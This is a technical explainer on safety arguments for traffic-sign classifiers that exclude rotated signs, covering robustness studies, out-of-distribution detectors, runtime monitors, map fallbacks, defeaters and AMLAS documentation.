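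Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made much smaller changes, rotating ordinary photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tested 775 versions of each picture, combining 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, and counted the picture as a failure if the network got any version wrong. Accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

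The 69% and 97% figures are for the worst case, not for all rotated pictures. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 30%. The risk product from the discussion of rarity requires an average failure rate, weighted by how often real signs come to rest at each angle. The worst case still matters because a real sign can get stuck at an angle that causes failure.

Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues raised it to 56% by combining two methods. During training, they made ten random versions of each picture and trained on the one the network handled worst. To classify a picture, they had the network label several slightly altered copies and took the most common answer. A team that rotates its existing sign pictures at random, the £500 option in the earlier cost calculation,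 should therefore test many angles separately rather than rely on average accuracy across them.

Results on traffic signs are more encouraging. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on the German benchmark that reached accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. For each kind of change, they scored robustness as the share of correctly classified signs that the network still classified correctly under every version of the change they tried. Both networks scored at least 93.9% for rotation.

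Berghoff and colleagues included random rotations of up to 15 degrees in the training, however, so a team that excludes rotation can't rely on their score. They suggest that a network's weaknesses partly reflect what its training data contain. Even a score of 93.9% would mean that 61 signs in 1,000 are misclassified at one or more angles. Combining changes usually lowered the score, in one case from 94.7% for shifting the picture and 93.0% for resizing it to 85.5% for doing both. A real twisted sign may also be dirty, partly hidden or wet, so a test of rotation alone will probably overestimate performance on the road.

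### Can newer models tell that a picture is turned?

A designer might hope to ask a more general model, such as a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in words, whether a sign looks twisted. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could name the rotation of a photograph. It used portraits, landscapes and scenes from daily life, and excluded pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are. The models had to choose between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows the results for 50 of the pictures, without extra hints.

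| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The models recognised upright pictures every time and upside-down ones fairly often. For quarter turns, they averaged between 45% and 50%, about what a model would score if it could tell that a picture was on its side but guessed which way it had turned. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on 1,000 other photographs, it improved on upside-down pictures, but gains at 90 degrees came with losses at 270, and vice versa.

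Naming an angle is a different task from reading a sign, so a model may read a crooked stop sign perfectly but misjudge how far it has turned. The direction of the turn does matter for arrows, though, because only a clockwise quarter turn makes "keep right" look like "keep left". Newer models may do better, so a team that wants to use one for this purpose should repeat the test with pictures of signs.

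### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

If the classifier can't flag an unusual picture, a separate check may be able to. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the model's training data, and they have several ways to test for one.

The check that needs the least computation uses the classifier's own output. *GOLD* (2021), a paper on dialogue systems, describes the usual rule, which is to reject an input if the highest probability falls below a threshold. A 90% threshold would reject the invented twisted sign above, but a 70% threshold would accept it as "no entry". Weiss and Tonella list two variants, one based on the gap between the two highest probabilities and one on how evenly the probability is spread across all classes. These checks are fast and simple, but Weiss and Tonella warn that they can severely overestimate the network's confidence.

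A check that needs more computation compares several predictions for the same picture. In a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of the network from different random starting points and treat disagreement between the copies as a warning. Another method, MC-Dropout, runs one network several times, randomly switching off different parts each time. Weiss and Tonella report that ensembles have generally done better, though they need more computing power and memory. But the copies usually learn from the same pictures. If none of them has seen a twisted sign, they may all make the same mistake, and there would be no disagreement to warn of it.

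A distance check uses features, the numbers that the network calculates from a picture before it scores the classes. It measures how far these features are from those of the nearest training pictures and raises an alarm if the distance is too great. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) describes a simpler version that stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature. This version can miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, heavy rain and severe damage may each lie within the stored range even if no training picture has both.

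Choosing the distance limit is also hard, because a small change in one feature can matter more than a large change in another. The team could set the limit so that only 1% of ordinary pictures exceed it. This would fix the false-alarm rate on similar roads, but the team still wouldn't know how many twisted signs the detector will catch. It may miss the most dangerous ones, such as a keep-right sign that now looks like keep left, because that sign's features will be close to those of many training pictures.

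Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Developers train it on ordinary pictures and then treat any picture it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, has a detector of this kind. Such a detector could plausibly catch an object with unusual shapes or textures, but a twisted stop sign is made of familiar red areas and white lines. The autoencoder might rebuild the twisted sign quite well, yet badly rebuild an ordinary sign in front of a complicated hedge.

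A detector can also check whether the features a classifier normally relies on are present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for aircraft, building on guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency. The proposed monitor discards a prediction if the features that the final part of the network depends on are absent from the network's internal calculations. This could catch a normal-looking picture that gets a confident prediction without those features. An ODD check would miss such a picture because it only tests whether the picture could plausibly come from the intended environment.

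### Uncertainty wrappers and York's safety monitors

An alarm is easier to use if it comes with an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the "uncertainty wrapper" to provide one. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two estimates. One is the classifier's error rate in tests under similar conditions, such as the same rain and light. The other is the chance that the input lies within the scope for which those tests are valid, judged from information such as the vehicle's location.

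The wrapper can combine the estimates by treating every out-of-scope answer as wrong. Suppose the classifier was right in 98% of tests in light rain, and the scope check gives a 90% chance that the input is in scope. The estimated chance of a correct answer is then 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88%, so the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 12%.

If the scope check covers only location and weather, a twisted sign in a British town on a clear day will pass, and the wrapper will report the low error rate measured on upright signs. To catch this, the designers would have to include some measure of the sign's angle, which they can do only if they have stated the exclusion precisely enough to measure it.

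The York group trains a monitor on pictures that the classifier finds difficult. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, started with 4,110 pictures of German speed-limit signs and a classifier that read 98% of such signs correctly. They worked as follows:

1. They added haze and blur at five levels each, which made 25 versions of the whole set and 102,750 pictures.
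2. They ran the classifier on each version and recorded its accuracy.
3. They labelled each version "normal operation" if the accuracy was at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop or hand over" if it was below 40%. This gave 15, 7 and 3 versions.
4. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single picture.

The monitor labelled 92% of test pictures correctly, compared with the 60% it would have scored by always choosing "normal operation". The 92% probably overstates its accuracy on new photographs, because Vardal and colleagues split the altered pictures at random, so versions of the same original photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. The monitor predicts how well the classifier does in general at a given level of haze and blur, and it can't detect whether the classifier has misread a particular sign.

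The same method could cover rotation. Adding five angles would make 125 versions and about 514,000 pictures, and the monitor could learn at which angles the classifier becomes unreliable. A team with rotated pictures of stop signs should simply train the classifier on them. But turning an arrow makes its correct label doubtful, so it makes sense to keep rotated arrows out of the classifier's training and use them to train the monitor to detect when the classifier is unreliable. The monitor still won't help with variations that nobody thought to include.

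### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is excluded and that the detector catches 95% of excluded inputs but also raises an alarm for 5% of ordinary ones. For a million signs, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded signs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary signs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
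| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 0.19%. A vehicle that passes 200 signs a day would have ten false alarms a day and meet an excluded sign about once every 50 days. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Ten false alarms a day do almost no harm if the vehicle only looks up the junction on its map, but each one risks a rear-end collision if it brakes hard. Vardal and colleagues also warn that people may ignore a monitor with too many false alarms or switch it off, and it would then catch no excluded signs.

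They suggest requiring several high-risk pictures before the monitor raises an alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% (0.05³). The detection rate would fall only to about 86% (0.95³), and 41% of alarms would be correct. The real improvement will be much smaller because frames of the same sign are similar. A sticker or odd background that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

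### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A deeper objection to relying on OOD detection is that it detects inputs unlike the training data, whereas a vehicle needs protection from wrong answers. If f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct one, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor as one that accepts every input in this set and rejects every other input, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

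The difference can be very large. Take the same million signs and assume that the classifier misreads half of the 100 excluded signs and 1% of the ordinary ones:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded signs | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary signs | 989,901 | 9,999 |

A perfect OOD detector would reject all 100 excluded signs and nothing else. In doing so, it would discard 50 of the classifier's correct answers and catch 50 of its 10,049 wrong ones, about 0.5%. A safety case that presents OOD detection as general protection against the classifier's mistakes would therefore be badly wrong.

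The detector may still be worth having for the excluded inputs. Errors caused by a sign's angle tend to last for the whole approach, so the 50 it catches may be more dangerous than 50 brief errors. Nobody can build the ideal monitor anyway, because it would need the correct answer, which isn't available on the road.

The definition ties the scope to one particular model, and a retrained classifier will be right and wrong on different inputs. A monitor tuned to the old version therefore needs to be tested again with the new one, even if the list of exclusions hasn't changed. The landing-system paper uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, to mean missing internal features, so an engineer who reads the term in a safety case should check which meaning applies.

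### Rejecting or straightening the picture

Once a check has raised an alarm, the vehicle can ignore the classifier's answer for that frame. This is harmless if the next frame is better, but if the alarm persists for the whole approach, the vehicle has only replaced a possibly wrong label with no label. That is better than reading a turned keep-right sign as "keep left", but it doesn't help if the sign is a stop sign and the vehicle drives past it. Alcorn and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car can't simply reject unknown objects on the road and has to estimate at least some of their properties.

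The Safety Critical Systems Club lists a more constructive option: replacing the strange input with the closest one that fits the training data. If a stop sign is rotated, for example, a program could turn the picture in steps until the classifier recognises it with high confidence. Niu and colleagues used a related method to identify how far a picture had been rotated. They showed GPT-4o four copies of each picture, each rotated a quarter turn further than the last, then corrected the answers for the added rotation and took the majority. Accuracy on pictures rotated by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%.

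Straightening is risky for signs whose meaning depends on direction. A program that rotates a sign until the classifier reports high confidence could turn a keep-left sign into a keep-right sign. The designers would have to restrict straightening to signs that mean the same at any angle, so the program would need to identify the type of sign first. It could identify a stop sign by its octagonal outline alone.

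### Checking the map and combining frames

A map doesn't depend on the camera, so if it records a stop sign at the junction, the vehicle can stop regardless of what the classifier reports. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a general version of this arrangement, in which simple conventional software provides behaviour that is always safe but may be slow, and a switch controls when it replaces the machine-learning output. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the conventional software and the switch. For twisted signs, the rule could be to stop at every mapped stop line unless something more reliable than the classifier shows that the sign has gone.

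In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 camera problems, including dirt, ice and a broken lens, in three collections of European traffic sign pictures. They compared classifiers that used one frame with classifiers that combined three, which needs no extra equipment. Combining three frames raised the best accuracy on undamaged German pictures from 99.35% to 100%. The best three-frame classifier also reached 100% on the German pictures under six of the 13 problems, but ice, broken lenses, extreme brightness and noise still caused many errors.

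Atif and colleagues altered every frame, so a clean frame can't explain the improvement. Pictures taken from different distances or positions evidently add enough information to overcome some problems that persist across frames. The researchers didn't test rotated signs, and they sorted the signs into at most nine broad groups, which is easier than telling 43 classes apart.

For a twisted sign, the benefit of a majority vote over three frames depends on why the classifier fails. Suppose it is wrong in 10% of frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If the classifier instead fails in every frame of 10% of signs because of their angle, the vote is still wrong in 10% of cases. The verification team can find out which applies by photographing each twisted sign over a whole approach and counting how many signs the classifier misclassifies in every frame.

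### Slowing down

Vardal and colleagues use their monitor's three labels to decide whether the vehicle drives normally, limits its top speed, or stops or hands over to a person. Their accuracy thresholds of 70% and 40% are examples, and a real team would have to derive its own from the vehicle's safety analysis.

Reducing speed from 30 to 20 mph gives the vehicle about nine seconds over the last 80 metres instead of six. At the ten frames a second assumed earlier, that is about 89 frames instead of 60. The extra frames may not help the classifier read the sign, but slowing down reduces the probability of harm even if the vehicle never recognises it. Braking distance is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so it falls by more than half, and a collision at 20 mph is less likely to kill someone.

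It does so only if something triggers the vehicle to slow down. A graded response could begin with a map check after a single alarm, slow the vehicle gently if the alarm continues and the map check is inconclusive, and stop it only if other evidence suggests a junction. This would also keep the many false alarms from causing sudden braking.

### When the protections fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of these protections understates how often both fail if the failures share a cause. Suppose the classifier misreads half of all twisted stop signs and the map lacks one stop sign in 100. If the two failures were unrelated, both would occur for 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of twisted stop signs. But roadworks can make the map out of date and also leave signs twisted, because lorries hit them and workers put up temporary ones that may be crooked from the start. If 20% of twisted stop signs are missing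 from the map, both protections fail for 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of them, 20 times as many.

Backup classifiers have a similar weakness. The Safety Critical Systems Club cautions that parallel networks may not be different enough if they share much of their training data. Alcorn and colleagues took the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified and tested them on AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same photographs. These networks misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses, so a majority vote of the three could have corrected at most one error in 1,000. Part of this overlap reflects how badly such networks do on random poses. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, failed on 75.5%. This suggests that a backup trained on different pictures is more useful, although YOLOv3 also has a different design.

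The failure is most complete when the component draws no box around the twisted sign. The classifier then has nothing to label, and a monitor that checks only the contents of boxes has nothing to check. There is no strange image to reject or straighten, no answers to combine across frames and no reason to slow down. Only the map, or a monitor that checks the whole frame, can still help. A missed sign is more likely in a storm, when remote staff may also be too busy to step in.

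The team can measure such joint failures directly by driving the complete vehicle past twisted signs on a test track, with the junction on the map in some runs and missing in others, and counting how often the vehicle neither stops nor slows down. If this happens in 4 of 50 independent runs without the map entry, the estimated joint failure rate for those conditions is 8%, even if multiplying the separate failure rates gives a different figure.

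## The argument for an exclusion, premise by premise

A team that left twisted signs out of its training data may have a survey of its routes, a cost calculation and a set of test-track results. These support a safety claim only once somebody has set out how they fit together. The argument below is a reconstruction, assembled from the reasons engineers give for exclusions and not copied from any standard. It has five premises:

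1. Definition: the designers have described the excluded set precisely enough to tell what falls in it.
2. Rarity: the set arises in service no more often than a stated rate.
3. Cost: covering the set is impossible, or would cost grossly more than the risk it removes.
4. Tolerance: when a member of the set arises, the system notices or the failure is tolerable.
5. Checking: the operator checks rarity and tolerance in service.

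Therefore, the exclusion does not defeat the claim that the component meets its safety requirements.

These premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because the remaining failures could exceed the limit even if twisted signs are as rare as stated and the vehicle usually copes with them. The argument also needs to state that the rate of encounters, multiplied by the share that end badly, stays within the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call such a condition a sideclaim and recommend writing sideclaims out, because much of the doubt left in a safety case often comes from them.

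### What would refute each premise

| Premise | What would refute it | Can another premise compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Two engineers sort the same photographs differently | No, because the other four premises all refer to the set |
| Rarity | A survey or a fleet log shows a higher rate | Yes, tolerance can, if the vehicle copes almost every time |
| Cost | Somebody gets adequate pictures cheaply | No. The risk may still be low, but the team has lost its reason for not collecting the data |
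| Tolerance | The complete vehicle drives past too many twisted signs on a test track | Yes, rarity can, if the rate is low enough |
| Checking | The check could not have revealed a change that mattered | Only briefly, while the original evidence is fresh |

Suppose the limit is one missed stop in ten million miles, or 0.1 per million. If the vehicle encounters six twisted stop signs per million miles, as assumed earlier, it may drive past at most one in 60 of them. If it drives past 8% of them, it may encounter at most 1.25 per million miles.

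The amount of testing a team can do limits this trade. By the rule of three, 50 test runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%. Showing that it is probably below one in 60 would take about 180 independent runs without a failure.

"Notices" also has to be read strictly, because the tolerance premise is true only if the vehicle notices in time and then responds effectively. An alarm gives no protection if it comes ten metres before the junction or if the vehicle ignores it.

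The rarer an excluded scenario is, the harder it is to check whether its rate has risen. The fleet of 100 vehicles assumed earlier drives three million miles a year, so it would pass about 18 twisted stop signs, and a doubling of the rate would probably be noticeable. For a scenario 30 times rarer, the expected number of encounters is 0.6 a year. If encounters are independent, the fleet has a 55% chance of meeting none in a year, and still a 30% chance if the true rate has doubled, so a year without encounters is weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen. Sign surveys and repair reports are better evidence because they count twisted signs whether or not a fleet vehicle has passed them.

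The operator must also act on what the check finds. Bloomfield and Rushby examine a similar promise that an AI system will be offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Monitoring has to detect the attack, staff have to revise the safety case, and someone has to switch the system off. Another team had put its confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the ones before it, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get about 22%. An operator who promises to find twisted signs, reassess the risk and warn the fleet should multiply the confidence in each step in the same way.

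### Why high cost proves nothing about safety

Suppose a sign detector's developers left stop signs out of its training data because pictures of them were very expensive. The premise about cost would be true, but the vehicle would still drive through every stop-sign junction missing from its map. The high cost of collecting data is therefore not evidence that leaving it out is safe.

The premise compares the cost with the risk, so it gives their ratio but not the size of the risk. Suppose an exclusion would lead to eight deaths over the life of a large fleet. At the value per death in the British safety regulator's checklist, that harm comes to about £10.7 million. If the missing data would cost £150 million, or 14 times as much, the team might well call the cost grossly disproportionate, even though leaving the data out would lead to eight deaths.

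The cost premise addresses a different objection, that the team could easily have trained on the missing scenario and didn't bother. That objection is fair even when the risk is small. So if the rarity and tolerance premises are sound but the cost premise is false, the vehicle can meet its limit even though the team should have done more.

### Adding up the exclusions

A safety case rarely has just one exclusion. Suppose the designers list 200 and show that each accounts for 0.00001 of the signs a vehicle passes. Together they account for 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002, or one sign in 500. A vehicle that passes 200 signs a day would meet any particular exclusion about once in 500 days, but it would meet one of the 200 about every two and a half days. If the combined limit were one sign in 1,000, each exclusion would use only 1% of it, but the full list would be twice the limit.

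Bloomfield and Rushby call a remaining concern "minor" if it is acceptable alone but many like it could add up to too much. Their example is warnings from an automatic code checker, where ten might be acceptable but 100 would not. They call concerns "negligible" if they stay harmless however many there are. An exclusion at 0.00001 is minor by this standard, so somebody has to keep a running total.

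Checking the total also prevents a team from getting around a limit on individual exclusions by splitting them, which it may do unintentionally. If each exclusion must be rarer than 0.0001, a team can split one exclusion at 0.002 into "signs turned 20 to 21 degrees", "signs turned 21 to 22 degrees" and so on until every piece passes, but the pieces still add up to 0.002. The team should also weight each term in the sum by harm.

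Adding frequencies can overstate the total but not understate it, because a sign that is both twisted and covered in ice counts twice. Adding the doubts about whether each frequency is right can give a total too large to be useful. In an earlier method, Bloomfield and Rushby took the doubt in a claim to be at most the sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it. If the team is 99% confident in each of 200 rarity claims, the doubts add up to 2, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts for general use, because it gives very low confidence in any large argument, almost regardless of how it is built.

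Many engineers distrust such figures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. Even without precise numbers, a couple of claims in a list of 200 rarity claims are probably wrong, and the size of the errors is what matters. An exclusion three times as common as stated adds only 0.00002 to the total. But if a fleet passes a twisted sign near its depot in one of every 100 sign passages, that exclusion adds 0.01, five times the stated total for all 200.

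### Assumption or claim

The designers can add the exclusion to the safety case as an assumption, such as "rotated signs do not occur on the route". Like any other assumption, it needs no evidence within the argument.

Alternatively, they can make it a claim, such as "rotated stop signs cause no more than 0.001 injuries per million miles". The premises then become smaller claims beneath it, and each needs its own evidence. This takes far more work, but it lets a reviewer reject the survey while accepting the test-track results. With an assumption, the reviewer can only accept or reject the whole thing.

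Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the benefit of this change with an example about software testing. Testers need a reference, called an oracle, that determines whether each result is correct. In the first version of the argument, the oracle's correctness is an assumption, held with 92% confidence. In the second, it is a claim supported by reviews of the oracle and by evidence that the specification is easy to test. Confidence in the oracle rises to 98%, and confidence that the software is correct rises from 96% to 98%. They admit that they made up the numbers, but the example shows how replacing the assumption with a claim gives engineers two pieces of work to do where they previously had nothing to improve.

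Stating a premise as an assumption is still the honest choice when someone else holds the evidence for it. The sign-detection team may have no access to the map, so its safety case can assume that the map shows 95% of the junctions with twisted stop signs. The vehicle's safety case must then include the same statement as a claim, supported by evidence from the map's makers. If the vehicle's safety case in turn assumes that the sign detector reads every stop sign, both documents look complete even though nobody has shown that the vehicle stops.

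The wording also matters, because a single photograph of a rotated sign disproves "rotated signs do not occur on the route", while a claim that they occur at a stated rate can still hold if the team counts that sighting.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or poorly supported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds:

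- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. A log showing that the vehicle drove past a twisted stop sign rebuts the claim that it always stops.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If the survey team found signs with a detector trained without twisted ones, its count of zero is unreliable.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from it to the claim. The survey may be perfectly accurate about signs and still not support a claim about how often vehicles pass them.

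Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published examples into seven categories to help analysts search for defeaters. They write most defeaters as a clause beginning with "unless". One closely resembles the case of an excluded sign. A drone's safety case claims that the wind is within limits, unless the wind-prediction model's training data lacked the winds around tall buildings. The right-hand column below applies each category to the twisted sign.

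| Category | A defeater for the exclusion of rotated signs |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Nobody has reported a rotated sign, so the team concludes that there are none |
| Context | Unless a storm turns signs along the route |
| Validity of evidence | Unless the test photographs show only upright signs |
| Requirements | Unless "severe damage" was meant to include a change of angle |
| Structure | Unless the same roadworks twist the sign and make the map out of date |
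| Adversary | Unless somebody turns signs on purpose |
| Uncertainty | Unless signs fail in a way that nobody has thought of |

The adversary row especially weakens the rarity premise. Failed bolts and careless lorry drivers cause cases at a fairly steady rate, which a team can estimate from past records. But a prankster with a spanner can turn every stop sign on a street in one night, and the team could not predict that from surveys of earlier months.

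The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and its categories overlap. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a fixed list may discourage analysts from thinking of anything new. The taxonomy is best used as a prompt after analysts have looked for flaws in the argument themselves, for example by building a case that the vehicle is unsafe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, suggest building such a case.

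Language models can help find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on the claims from two safety cases with 123 known defeaters between them. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters, partly identified over a third and missed 17, including some that cast doubt on an unspoken assumption. Newer models may do better, but when a safety case places an exclusion in an assumption, an automated review that finds no defeaters is weak evidence that the exclusion is justified.

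### A card for the rotated sign

"Unless rotated signs occur on the route" is a start, but it doesn't tell a reviewer which signs, how far they have turned or what happens next. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, observe that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and turned these into a one-page card organised by what, why, who, when, where and how. Filled in for the rotated sign, a shortened card might read:

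| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | Unless stop signs turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane occur on the route |
| Claim it attacks | Rotated stop signs cause no more than 0.001 injuries per million miles |
| Why it matters | The classifier may miss such a sign for the whole approach |
| Who reviewed it | A perception engineer, a sign-maintenance contractor and an independent safety assessor |
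| When it arises | After collisions, storms and roadworks |
| Where it applies | Every junction controlled by a stop sign, above all those missing from the map |
| Response | Rotated signs do occur. The vehicle stops at every mapped stop line whatever the classifier reports, the training data include rotated and staged pictures, and staff survey the route weekly |
| Remaining risk | A newly twisted sign at a junction that the map does not show |
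| Reopen if | The survey finds a higher rate, the fleet grows or moves, or the developers retrain the classifier |

The response is to concede that rotated signs occur on the route but dispute the consequence. This is possible only because the exclusion is a quantitative claim. The same defeater would refute an assumption that rotated signs do not occur on the route.

A completed card can still contain a poor response. In Gohar and colleagues' worked example, a drone's sensors disagree when something partly hides an obstacle or clutters the radar picture, and the drone switches between avoiding the obstacle and ignoring it. The listed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing towards the sun. This may help with glare, which the card lists as a trigger, but it does nothing about radar clutter. The card does list two limitations: some aircraft can't use the remedy, and a risk of missed obstacles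 remains. A reviewer should compare the response with the description line by line.

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", or choosing defeaters that make the case look robust. For example, a team could write 50 careful cards about wildlife warnings and none about stop signs. They have not yet tested the cards with users, so it isn't known whether the cards improve safety cases or only make them tidier.

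### The argument applied to rotated signs

The definition premise holds for stop signs turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane if the team measures the angle from the vertical and decides whether hand-held stop paddles belong to the set. Measuring from the vertical ensures that a tilted camera doesn't change which signs count.

The rarity premise holds on a route that staff survey regularly. Without a survey, the team has little evidence either way. In the English maintenance pictures that Mok and colleagues labelled, the most common defect was a detached or insecure sign face, with 184 cases in 970 pairs, so loose signs are evidently an ordinary fault. But about four in ten of the signs in that collection are damaged, which is very unlikely to be the share on the road, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often signs come loose there.

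The cost premise fails because rotated pictures and staged photographs would each cost less than the harm they prevent, so the team can't justify leaving rotated stop signs out of the training data entirely.

Adding both kinds of picture leaves a narrower exclusion, covering signs that real accidents have twisted. Driving around to photograph such signs would cost £33.3 million. If the photographs raised the share of the risk removed from 80% to 90%, the extra benefit would be worth about £2,250, and the cost would be nearly 15,000 times that. The cost premise is therefore true for this narrower exclusion.

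Tolerance depends mainly on the map. The earlier assumptions gave 0.03 injuries per million miles from rotated stop signs, and this calculation takes that as the figure for a vehicle with no map. If a vehicle with a map stops at every junction the map shows, the remaining risk in injuries per million miles is:

| Training data | 20% of the junctions with twisted signs missing from the map | 5% missing |
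|---|---|---|
| No rotated signs | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Rotated and staged pictures added, removing 80% of the risk | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

Only the combination of better training data and a better map meets the limit of 0.001 on the card. The argument therefore holds for a fleet that drives surveyed, well-mapped routes and whose classifier has already been trained on rotated and staged pictures. It is much weaker for a car that private owners may drive anywhere, because the manufacturer can't survey every road and may learn of a twisted sign only after a crash.

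A rotated wildlife warning, by contrast, causes about 0.0008 injuries per million miles under the earlier assumptions, nearly all from needless braking, so it meets the same limit even without the map. But a team that already has a program for rotating stop signs can rotate wildlife warnings with almost no extra work, so it has no good reason to leave them out of the training data.

Training a classifier on keep-right arrows that have been turned to point left would not help, because no training data can restore the sign's original meaning. But leaving them out is justified only if the vehicle can tolerate the classifier's error, and the classifier may confidently report "keep left" without raising an alarm. The argument for exclusion therefore holds where the map records which side to pass, but fails at a temporary traffic island that no map shows.

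A stop sign that has swivelled edge-on to the camera is a simpler case. Training can't help because the sign's face isn't visible. The exclusion is easy to defend if the junction is on the map. Otherwise, the vehicle has no more information than a human driver who doesn't know the road.

The argument can still fail because of how the component's requirement is worded. If the 95% is an average over all signs, missing every rotated one uses only 0.03 percentage points of the 5% allowance. The conclusion is then true but gives almost no information about safety. If the 95% applies to each sign, missing a single rotated sign throughout the approach breaks the requirement, no matter how rare such signs are or how good the map is. The team then has to rewrite the requirement to explicitly exclude rotated signs, and give the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle a separate requirement to stop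 at those junctions.

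## How exclusions are recorded

A team that rewrites a requirement to leave out some rotated signs has to update every document that depends on that requirement. For example, turning a keep-left or keep-right sign changes its apparent meaning, so a team might train on stop signs at every angle but leave out arrow signs turned more than 20 degrees in their own plane.

### The AMLAS documents

AMLAS gives each of its documents a letter, and six of them should mention the turned arrows. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

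| Document | Purpose | Entry about rotated signs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment description [B] | Describes where the system will operate | Collisions, storms and failed bolts can turn any sign to any angle, including arrow signs on traffic islands |
| ML safety requirements [H] | State how well the model must perform, and under which conditions | Stop signs: the required score at every angle. Arrow signs: the required score up to 20 degrees. Beyond that, the vehicle must not rely on the classifier |
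| Data requirements [L] | State what the datasets must contain | Training data: stop signs in every 10-degree band, no arrow signs beyond 20 degrees. Verification data: at least 60 photographs of arrow signs beyond 20 degrees |
| Data requirements justification report [M] | Explains why data of that kind are sufficient | A keep-left sign given a quarter turn looks like a keep-right sign, so training on it would give the model contradictory labels |
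| Data generation log [Q] | Records decisions made while collecting and altering data | The team limited the rotation program to 20 degrees for arrow signs and removed 11 photographs that exceeded the limit |
| Data validation results [S] | Compare the finished datasets with the data requirements | Training data: no arrow signs beyond 20 degrees. Verification data: 48 photographs of the required 60, with a reason for the shortfall |

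The last entry follows Hawkins and colleagues' rule for checking the data: "Discrepancies identified between the data generated and the ML data requirement shall be justified." The 12 missing verification photographs are a discrepancy, but the missing training pictures are not, because the data requirements did not include them. If the requirements had included every sign at every angle, the same training data would have violated them, and the team would have had to justify the gap when reporting the validation results.

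Where the team records its reason for an exclusion also affects how a reviewer can challenge it. In the GSN pattern for the data argument, the justification report is evidence that the data requirements are good enough, and the validation results are evidence that the data meet them. The data generation log is only context. A reason recorded only in the log supports no claim, so a reviewer who works through the claims may never examine it.

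The rule also can't catch a variation, such as rotation, that nobody listed in the requirements. The environment description is the best place to prevent such omissions, because it describes the road rather than the dataset. A reviewer can compare it with the ML safety requirements and ask what happened to any condition that appears only in the description.

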